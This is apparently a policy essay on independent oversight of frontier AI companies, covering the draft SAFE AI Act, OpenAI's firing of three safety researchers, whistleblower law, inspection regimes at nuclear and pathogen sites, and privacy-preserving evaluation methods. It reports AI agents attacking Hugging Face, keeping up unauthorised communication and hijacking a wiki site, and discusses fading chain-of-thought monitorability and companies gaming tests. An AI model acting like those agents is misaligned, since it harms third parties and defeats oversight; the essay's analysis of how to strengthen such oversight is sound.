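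Even a capable regulator needs penalties large enough to deter violations. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. The law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine is about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of them. New York's maximum rises to $3 million, or 0.6%, for repeat violations. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be about $15 million for the same company, and far more for OpenAI or Anthropic.

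### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. The groups called for mandatory independent audits and binding federal standards (ARI, 2026).

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy have since proposed going further in Congress. On November 19, they released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require incident reporting, establish civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The draft text followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

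The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would rely on independent organisations for verification.

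California officials depend on the company to assess its internal models and summarise the results. An evaluator inside the company could run the tests and notice what a summary left out. The company also couldn't dismiss the evaluator over an unwelcome finding, whereas Anthropic could dismiss METR.

How much this would have helped with the Hugging Face attack depends on when the evaluators' access began. The attack happened while OpenAI was running its own tests, so evaluators who arrived only for a final check before internal use might have missed it. Evaluators who could also see security alerts during development could have asked on June 27 why staff were letting agents continue their unauthorised communication. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face might have been able to sue OpenAI and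 demand some of the evidence in court.

Placing evaluators inside companies would not by itself inform the public, and the government reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its findings. Congress could require the evaluators to publish their conclusions and a redaction statement for each model, so that officials could not quietly withhold unfavourable results or disclose only those about companies they disliked.

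The draft would also be slow to take effect. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most other measures would start 18 months later. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

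## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Outside reviewers depend on an AI company's staff to explain its records and point out any that are missing.

Korbak had also studied why the chains of thought of OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class, had become harder to monitor. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on the same problem and on the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before joining OpenAI, where she helped run its work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

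### The two accounts

OpenAI has given its reasons only in general terms. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's October 9 statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denied that the dismissals concerned "speaking out".

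The three researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on October 8, and each posted a short explanation online.

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this orally and gave no details | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its rules during the investigation |
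| Balesni | He believes all three put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | He kept his managers informed of his work with other companies and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

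News reports are more specific about what OpenAI suspected, but they do not fully agree. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) refers instead to suspected leaks of model designs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a report that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

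Greenblatt was one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak had good reason to be in touch with him. Nobody has said publicly whether the chats were about the investigation. The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Someone leaking secrets would want to leave no record, but careful people also use the setting in case their phone is stolen.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article on September 1 about the technique behind Astra. They say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI never raised with them.

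Much of the dispute is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing its policies during the investigation. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the policies that applied last summer, which should not require revealing anything the researchers shared. Without those policies or the messages themselves, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a serious leak or objected to ordinary work with evaluators.

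Either way, an employee who hears that Korbak lost his job over contact with METR, but not what he did wrong, may decide to tell METR as little as possible. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify limiting evaluators' access. They asked the company to keep a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.

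On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested answers by November 13, but no reply appears to be public. None of the researchers appears to have sued.

### What employees can tell an evaluator

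An evaluator may not know what a company has left out. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts missed most of the Hugging Face attack. An employee who understood how the company had chosen them might have warned the investigators on the first day.

Employees can also tell when a true statement is misleading. Anyone at Anthropic who had seen the company's private estimate of its research speed-up would have known how much the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" left out.

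The House letter gives a more troubling example. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31. The two employees could have pointed out the omission immediately.

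An employee who sees only one project may not know that another team has already fixed a problem, and one who lost an argument may exaggerate the danger. But an evaluator with access to the records can check an employee's tip, which is much easier than finding the problem without one.

### Why a security team would want limits

A security team can't simply trust employees to decide what is safe to share, because a spy could give an outsider a valuable research method and call the conversation safety work. If the messages have disappeared, the team can't find out whether an employee sent a warning or a training method. An insider-threat programme would have good reason to investigate in either case.

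Monitoring a model's reasoning is especially awkward to discuss with evaluators. If a new architecture lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, evaluators need to know that monitoring has become less reliable. An employee can tell them so without explaining the architecture, but they will naturally ask why, and a full answer might help a rival build a similar model.

These are good reasons to control how employees share technical details and to require them to use a channel that keeps records, but they don't justify stopping an employee from telling an approved evaluator that the evidence is incomplete.

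### Aschenbrenner and the exit agreements

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team working on how to keep very capable future AI under control, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. The company accused both of leaking information, but Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what they had allegedly leaked (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*).

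Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a document of ideas about safety and security on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential about it, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

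Aschenbrenner had also sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's protection against foreign theft, and he said the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. As in 2026, the employee gave a fairly detailed public account and the company gave a much vaguer one, possibly for legal reasons. Both Aschenbrenner and Balesni said they had removed sensitive details and followed normal practice. If OpenAI disagreed about what was normal in 2024, it had two years to give its staff a clear rule.

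In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

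OpenAI already had separate confidentiality agreements, so the non-disparagement terms had little to do with security. A former employee could have broken them just by calling the company careless. The terms also made former employees' silence useless as evidence, since outsiders could not tell whether someone who stayed quiet was satisfied or had signed the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up his claim to his shares by refusing to sign, later told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI.

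### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting information, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it, if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem.

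Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This burden of proof would matter if the company said the employee had also broken its information rules.

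But METR is not on the list of people an employee may tell. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted by Nolan, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not take a position on whether OpenAI was right to fire the researchers.

A member of a company's safety team may know about an unreleased model that the company has not told METR about. Whether SB 53 protects an employee who discloses the model depends on whom they tell and what they report.

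| What the employee does | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| Tells METR that staff are using the model | No |
| Tells METR that the model could cause a catastrophe | No, however strong the evidence |
| Tells the attorney general only that the model exists | Probably not, since that shows neither a danger nor a violation |
| Tells the attorney general that the company skipped a risk assessment required by its own published framework | Yes, with reasonable cause |
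| Reports the skipped assessment to a manager | Yes, with reasonable cause |

METR might understand the significance of the model much better than the attorney general's staff, and it already keeps secrets of this kind, but the employee would be legally safer going to the attorney general. This is true even if the evaluator works inside the company, because an embedded evaluator is not an employee with authority to fix the problem. If the company has told staff to speak freely with evaluators, as Anthropic has, staff who do so are relying on the company's permission, and they may later disagree with the company about what that permission covered.

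An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on more general laws. California protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law to the government or a superior, but makes an exception for employers' rules protecting trade secrets. A 2016 federal law protects people from liability under trade secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Neither law would protect an engineer for telling METR about the model.

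The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill only some of these gaps. Republican senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill would protect employees and contractors in any role who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to waive these protections.

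That bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company. It would probably have protected Aschenbrenner for his memo to the board, but not for sharing his other document with three outside researchers. It also would not protect someone who told METR about an unreleased model.

### A rule for talking to evaluators

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed broader protection in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted staff to be able to raise concerns anonymously with a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets, but wanted staff to be free to go public if that failed.

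A narrower rule could apply to evaluators who already have a confidentiality agreement with the company. Employees could tell these evaluators, without asking permission, that:

- a relevant model, test or incident exists that they have not seen
- a report or public statement is misleading, and which records would show why
- a safeguard was switched off, or a manager overruled a warning

Employees could not hand over weights, access keys, source code, customers' data, unfixed security flaws, or details of a model's architecture or training. An evaluator who needed such details would have to ask the company for them and could publicly report if it refused. In the example above, the employee could tell METR that the model existed and what staff used it for, but not how the company had built it.

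To deal with disappearing messages, employees would have to use a channel that kept a copy of their conversations with an outside law firm. The company could read a conversation only if it showed the firm specific evidence of a leak.

Companies would object that even a model's existence can be valuable information, and that METR had two security incidents in 2026. But they already trust approved evaluators with similar secrets, so one more adds little risk. Their better objection is that an employee may give away a design during a technical conversation without noticing. Training would help, and a company could treat an honest mistake differently from deliberate leaking, especially if the employee reported it quickly.

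Whistleblowers' advocates would object that the company still chooses who counts as an approved evaluator and can end the arrangement. A law could require companies to keep at least one such evaluator and ban them from dismissing it over a tip. An employee might also fear that the stored messages would reveal who had spoken. The law firm could keep names separately, though people on a small team might still guess who it was.

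The hardest disagreement is about going to the press. Nolan notes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed it only after independent researchers did. A journalist could have told the public sooner, but journalists have no duty to keep technical secrets. One compromise would be to protect employees who go public about a company's conduct, provided they reveal no technical secrets and have first reported the problem to a regulator and waited a fixed period for a response. Companies would still fear that employees might misjudge what was secret, and an employee might think the danger too urgent to wait.

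## Inspection under secrecy at nuclear sites and pathogen laboratories

For decades, governments have inspected nuclear plants, disease laboratories and weapons sites without publishing everything their inspectors see. Laws or treaties generally authorize these inspections, so an operator can't simply decline them, whereas an AI company can decline a visit from METR. Some of these regimes have kept too much secret, with consequences that later became public.

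### Where the nuclear regulator drew the line

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants and can order them to shut down. Its inspectors check safety, such as whether the cooling equipment works, and security, such as whether the guards could stop an armed attack. Every three years they hold a force-on-force exercise at each plant, in which a mock attack force tries to reach enough equipment to damage the reactor.

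Before September 11, 2001, the agency published most of what it found on both subjects. The NRC (2008) explained that it had considered the risk of publishing more and had withheld only security information that specifically needed protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2008), a campaign group, recalled long discussions around 1999 about whether publishing security findings would reveal too much to saboteurs.

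In 2002 the NRC decided to withhold information that would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit". Two years later, the commissioners extended this to anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to an attacker (Reyes, 2004, *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure*). Many ordinary facts about a plant could meet the second test. The commissioners also told staff to stop publishing any security results, and the NRC (2004) announced that it would keep inspecting plants' security without releasing its findings. That October the NRC blocked public access to its online document library while staff searched it for sensitive material.

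Reyes, the agency's senior staff official, still wanted most engineering information to stay public. Reyes argued that people had a legal right to take part in licensing and needed the information to do so, and that an attacker could often find the same facts in textbooks. Strict controls might also reduce safety by making it harder for a plant's own staff to share information. Reyes suggested that it was sometimes better to assume attackers had a piece of information and strengthen the plant's defences accordingly.

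The complete ban on publishing security results lasted less than two years. *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (Reyes, 2006) acknowledged that the ban kept the public out of regulatory decisions, and proposed publishing the cover letter of each security inspection report. If a plant had only a temporary fix for a serious weakness, the agency would withhold the letter until inspectors had verified a permanent one. Staff expected publishing the letters to require one extra full-time employee a year, compared with six for redacting and publishing the reports themselves, which would have added little information. The commissioners decided to publish letters that would say whether inspectors had found a problem (EHS Today, *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released*).

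*Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Borchardt, 2008) reports that people living near the plants complained that they heard about security only through "the news media or rumor mill". In 2012 the NRC put security results back on the public chart that summarises each plant's performance. The new chart showed unresolved security findings at several plants, including Fermi, Palo Verde and Salem, that the old one had left out. The NRC also made the change because of a concern, recorded in its *Operating Reactor Security Assessment Program* (2012), that assessing safety and security separately could limit its own response to a plant.

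| What the public learns | Safety finding | Security finding |
|---|---|---|
| Which plant | Yes | Yes |
| How serious | One of four colours, from green to red | Green if very minor, blue for anything worse |
| What was wrong | Yes, in the inspection report | No |

### What the public can't tell from the totals

The NRC also publishes national totals in its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. In 2025 it carried out 162 security inspections and made 64 findings, 48% fewer findings than the year before. Part of the drop came from better results in areas such as access control. But the agency had also changed how it inspected, and a government shutdown had cut the number of inspections from 180, so readers of the public version can't tell how much of the drop reflects better security.

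Guards performed effectively in 30 of the year's 33 mock attacks and ineffectively in two. The public report does not name the sites that did badly. The Project On Government Oversight (2008), a watchdog group, had objected to this years earlier, asking what someone living near the Indian Point plant in New York could learn from such a report. Every ineffective exercise since 2018 has led to a green finding, so a plant that failed a mock attack can look the same on the chart as one with a minor lapse.

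In April 2026 the commissioners decided that the NRC would stop running these exercises after the current three-year cycle and instead observe one that the plant conducts itself (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, calls this legally dubious, since a 2005 law requires the inspections. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long opposed such changes. He recounts that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants, and 27 had failed despite preparing in advance. The agency shut the programme down that summer under pressure from the industry, and restored it only after dissenting staff went to the press.

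If plants made the exercises easier, the published totals would improve, and the public would have little way of noticing. The same would be true if an AI company ran its own safety tests and published only how many its models had passed.

Confidential inspection can also miss what employees know. In March 2007, a letter alleged that guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were napping on duty and covering for one another. The NRC closed the case that August after concluding the concerns were unsubstantiated. The next month, a New York television station obtained a guard's video of colleagues asleep.

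### A uranium spill hidden by a security policy

The NRC's worst error of this kind concerned two plants that process highly enriched uranium for the navy. In 2004 the Department of Energy warned that someone who collected enough of the public documents about the plants could find weaknesses in their security. The NRC responded by marking all correspondence about the navy work "Official Use Only" and removing 1,740 documents from its public library, and it kept this policy secret.

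On March 6, 2006, about 35 litres of uranium solution leaked at one of the plants, in Erwin, Tennessee. The volume was large enough for an accidental nuclear chain reaction, which would probably have injured or killed at least one worker. Two senior members of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2007) complained in a letter that the NRC did not tell Congress or the public until April 2007, 13 months after the leak. In the meantime, the NRC had also amended the plant's licence without telling residents, who had a right to request a hearing.

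NRC chairman Klein (2007) conceded that the agency had not explicitly addressed the public's hearing rights when it adopted its blanket secrecy policy. The agency had given Tennessee's radiation officials its inspection report three months after the spill, and an inspector had spoken to the mayor of Erwin. The agency dropped the policy in September 2007. The policy had covered about 1,900 documents and 45 licence amendments, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007).

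The NRC worked with the plant to fix the hazard, so the policy does not seem to have prolonged the danger to workers. But residents had no say in whether the fix was good enough. Details of how the plant handled uranium might have helped a thief, but the date and size of the spill and the risk to workers would not have.

AI companies could likewise publish reports on a model's conduct and withhold details of their security, but the two would be harder to separate than at a reactor, because a misaligned model could read the reports. The NRC also has a settled security standard, the "design-basis threat", which specifies the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. RAND's security levels could play that role for model weights. No agreed equivalent exists for misalignment, so a green or blue label for a model's alignment would conceal a judgement that experts might dispute.

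### Accidents at laboratories the public can't identify

American laboratories that hold "select agents", such as anthrax and Ebola, must register with a programme run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture. A 2002 bioterrorism law restricted what the government could disclose about these laboratories. When USA TODAY investigated accidents in 2014, the Department of Agriculture told the newspaper that the law protected "all of the information", according to barfblog's *Hundreds of U.S. bioterror lab mishaps cloaked in secrecy*. The programme covered more than 1,000 laboratories at 324 organisations, but its yearly reports to Congress contained little beyond the number of incidents (Infowarrior's *Hundreds of bioterror lab mishaps cloaked in secrecy*).

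Journalists then found hundreds of accidents, violations and near misses in a 2015 investigation carried by 13News Now. More than 100 laboratories had committed the most serious kinds of safety or security breach, and regulators had kept all their names secret. Infected cattle from one university's vaccine experiments had repeatedly been slaughtered and sold as meat. The secrecy had also protected the CDC, one of the two agencies that enforced the rules. The Washington Times (2016) reports that USA TODAY learned in 2016, after a long fight over records, that regulators had secretly taken action against the CDC's own laboratories six times for "serious or repeated violations".

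The programme published its first public report in 2016, 14 years after the law, in response to a White House call for more transparency. The South China Morning Post notes that it still did not name laboratories that had had serious accidents. The regulators counted 177 incidents in 2016 that might have exposed nearly 1,000 workers, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2017). They suspended four organisations' licences, one of them after a confidential complaint, and again published no names.

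Secrecy probably delayed the spread of lessons more than it delayed repairs at any one laboratory. Regulators knew about the accidents that laboratories reported, and they could stop the work. But in 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, was still asking for a way for laboratories to share lessons from accidents. GAO (2009) also asked for a clear definition of "exposure", without which even the confidential counts were hard to interpret. The Department of Agriculture revised the definition the following year.

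Regulators also had to rely on laboratories to report honestly. Texas A&M University did not tell the CDC about a worker's 2006 infection with Brucella bacteria until a watchdog group requested its records in 2007. The disclosure led the CDC to suspend the university's research on select agents. It is unknown how many similar cases went unreported because no one requested the records.

Many laboratories publish papers on the organisms they study, which weakens the best argument for hiding a laboratory's name, that a thief could learn where to find a pathogen. Britain posts enforcement actions and prosecutions online. When USA TODAY asked six American agencies about accidents in their own laboratories, five released at least some information within about a week, according to WKYC.

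The reason hardly applies to AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic are publicly known to hold frontier models. California's anonymised yearly summaries of AI incidents could still end up like the laboratory reports, with a count of incidents but too little about their causes for other companies to learn from.

An inspector who has seen every item on a laboratory's or an AI company's inventory can't be sure that there are no others, because a laboratory can grow more of a pathogen from a small sample and a company can copy model weights exactly. Samples can also be forgotten, as in 2014, when staff at the National Institutes of Health found vials of smallpox in a cold-storage room. Laboratory regulators at least have a fixed list of dangerous organisms and can suspend a licence, whereas METR has no equivalent list or power for AI models.

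### Managed access to chemical sites

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member country can demand an inspection of a site in another. The site may hold legitimate military or commercial secrets, so the treaty sets out a procedure called managed access. Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* describes the steps:

1. The country making the request identifies the site and explains what violation it suspects. The inspected country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. Neither country's citizens may serve on the team.
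2. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, their hosts must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. The two sides negotiate its boundary. Once there, inspectors monitor the exits themselves and may sample the air, soil and waste water around the edge.
3. The hosts brief the inspectors and point out anything they consider sensitive and unrelated to the suspected violation. They must allow the team inside no more than 108 hours after it entered the country.
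4. Inside, the hosts may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit the analysis of samples to whether these contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, or the substances those chemicals break down into. They may also let inspectors into only some of the buildings, but the inspectors choose which.
5. For anything they have hidden, the hosts must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that it has nothing to do with the violation. They might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

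Inspectors may not record clearly irrelevant information and must start with the least intrusive method that could work. A country may protect its national security but may not use that right to hide a violation.

The fifth step would have helped in the Hugging Face investigation, because a rule like the treaty's would have required OpenAI to offer a substitute for access to the model it had locked away. For example, OpenAI could have run the investigators' experiments itself on an isolated system while they watched. The fourth step would also have helped, because transcripts the investigators chose at random would have been a fairer sample than OpenAI's first selection.

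Limited sampling could work for company records. An investigator might run an agreed search over all of a company's training logs and see only the matching entries. This is harder than testing for nerve agent because the treaty lists chemicals, but no comparable list exists of entries that would prove a model misaligned. A search that is too narrow would miss new kinds of misconduct, as an early search for deception did in the Hugging Face case.

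The treaty's timetable would not suit AI companies. Chemicals can leave traces in soil or on walls long after an attempted cleanup, but a company could delete a log in seconds, well before an inspector arrived. It would need to keep tamper-evident records all the time, not just after learning of an inspection. Managed access also depends on a right of entry that countries accepted by joining the treaty, and evaluators have no such right at AI companies in the United States. Even among countries, there is little experience of challenge inspections to learn from, because none took place in the treaty's first 25 years, although inspectors routinely visit declared sites.

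### Yes-or-no answers about warheads

Arms control researchers have studied a stricter method, called an information barrier, for confirming that a container holds a real nuclear warhead, for instance before a country dismantles it. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its full readings would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. An information barrier therefore puts the detector and a simple computer inside a sealed case. The computer analyses the readings and lights a green or red lamp, which is all the inspector sees.

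The two sides must agree in advance what the green lamp means. In one approach, the computer checks a few attributes, such as whether plutonium is present, whether its mix of isotopes is typical of weapons, and whether there is more than a set amount of it. In another, it compares the readings with those from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The second approach can detect subtler fakes, but someone has to establish that the reference warhead is real, and the device has to store secret data about it.

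The host also fears that the device could secretly record or transmit the readings, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green every time. Britain and Norway began working on the problem together in 2007 and developed a device with simple parts that both could examine. Inspectors can test such a device on materials that should turn the lamp red. They can also pick one of several identical devices at random for the inspection and take another apart.

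A sealed computer could also answer yes-or-no questions about a company's models or records, but the method is easier to use on warheads for two reasons. First, a warhead is a physical object that inspectors can count, seal and track until it is dismantled, whereas confirming that a company has deleted one copy of a model's weights does not rule out other copies. Second, both sides can agree on a threshold for a physical measurement of a warhead's composition, but there is no agreed way to measure something like whether a model would deceive its developers.

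Even when the parties agree on what to measure, a yes-or-no result can omit the most important fact. If an information barrier had checked in August 2026 whether Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up was below 2, it would have shown a green light without revealing how close the estimate was to 2.

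## Technical methods for checking claims without revealing secrets

An information barrier for warheads mainly protects the host's secrets, but when an outsider tests an AI model, both sides have secrets to protect. The company fears that its weights will leak, and the evaluator fears that the company will get hold of the test questions and train on them, which would make a high score meaningless. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argued that a reliable test has to protect both sides, and that existing methods neglected the evaluator.

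They define the problem with four sets of information. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M. The first overlap arises because evaluators often want access to a model's internals or training data. The second is less obvious. The company wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, and the easiest way to find out is to watch, which would also reveal test questions the company has no real need to read.

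Evaluators usually send their questions to a model running on the company's own computers. The company may promise not to record the questions, but the evaluator can't verify that it keeps the promise. For that reason, the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test gave OpenAI's o3 only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private one. Knowing the test method can also be enough to cheat. Volkswagen's software detected the conditions of the US emissions test, such as the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the car ran.

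One objection to keeping test methods secret from companies is that companies know their own models best and could help evaluators test them. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic staff said they could have helped it find more if they had known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators waste some time rediscovering what the company already knows. Their argument is convincing for a fixed set of questions that a company could train on. It matters less for an investigation like the one at OpenAI, where the questions were agreed in advance.

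Four methods can protect one or both sides, and they differ in what they establish and for whom.

| Method | What it establishes | Who can check | Extra computing | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access | What the evaluator saw | The evaluator | Little or none | The company's choice of what to show; for everyone else, the evaluator's word |
| Secure enclave | That approved code ran | Anyone with the certificate and the code's fingerprint | Usually small | The chip maker, the code and the machine's physical security |
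| Commitment | That a file has not changed | Anyone who later sees the file | One pass through the file | Whoever chose the file |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a committed model produced an output | Anyone with the proof | Dozens of times normal use | The proof software, and that the committed model is the relevant one |

### Supervised access

The most established method is to let evaluators work on company premises, as METR did at OpenAI and Anthropic. They can follow up on anything odd they notice, which no automated check does well. But the company can usually see what they do, and nobody else can confirm what they saw. Beers and Toner (2025) add in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that such visits are hard to scale because they often require long legal agreements and a secure building.

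The nonprofit OpenMined has built software that lets outsiders analyze a company's data remotely. In a 2023 pilot, the French video site Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers made-up data to write their code with. Dailymotion reviewed the research question and the code, then ran the code on the real data. Without seeing the underlying records, the researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

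The pilot protected Dailymotion's data well but not the researchers' methods. The researchers also had to trust that Dailymotion had uploaded complete and accurate data.

The same approach can be used to search a model's training data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, ran a pilot with OpenMined to see whether an outsider could find documents about particular biological agents in a private dataset. A simple keyword method found most of them. The pilot mainly tested the procedure, and a more advanced search might find documents that avoid the obvious words.

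### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data and programs hidden even from the machine's owner. A test in an enclave has four steps:

1. The company and the evaluator inspect the test program and agree on what it may output.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a certificate containing the program's fingerprint. This is called attestation.
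3. Each side checks the certificate, then sends its secrets in encrypted form, the company its weights and the evaluator its questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed output, such as a score.

In 2024, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute worked with OpenMined to test a model inside an enclave, using a setup that kept the questions from Anthropic and the weights from the institute. Each side had to approve the computation. The test used GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, and a public set of biology questions. Beers and Toner report that it took less than two hours once the model and questions were loaded.

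The model and the questions were both public, so the pilot tested the procedure without putting real secrets at risk. Anthropic could also read the test code, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that the institute could see the model's architecture, which frontier companies usually keep secret. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* calls the test small-scale. The nonprofit has since evaluated a proprietary model, as reported in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

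Enclaves can also give evaluators limited access to a model's internals. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclaves, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that lets an auditor record or alter a model's internal values while it runs. This could help an auditor detect lying or falsified answers. But someone who collected enough of those values might be able to reconstruct part of the model, so the design restricts and monitors what the auditor can take out.

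A model in an enclave runs at close to normal speed, so the main drawback is that the evaluator has to trust the hardware. Nvidia's protection for its H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. This is a serious gap if the company being checked owns the building and machines. An evaluator could reduce the risk by using a third party's data centre, but the company would then have to send its encrypted weights there.

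The software around an enclave can fail too. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) describes a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. Afterwards, the AI routing service OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. The incident shows why an auditor should also examine the software that handles a prompt before and after it reaches the enclave, though it doesn't show that anyone broke the enclave hardware.

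### Cryptographic commitments

A commitment lets a company fix a piece of information now and reveal it later, or never. The simplest kind uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. A common type produces a fingerprint of 256 bits, or 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model would produce a completely different fingerprint. Producing two models with the same fingerprint would take a company about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

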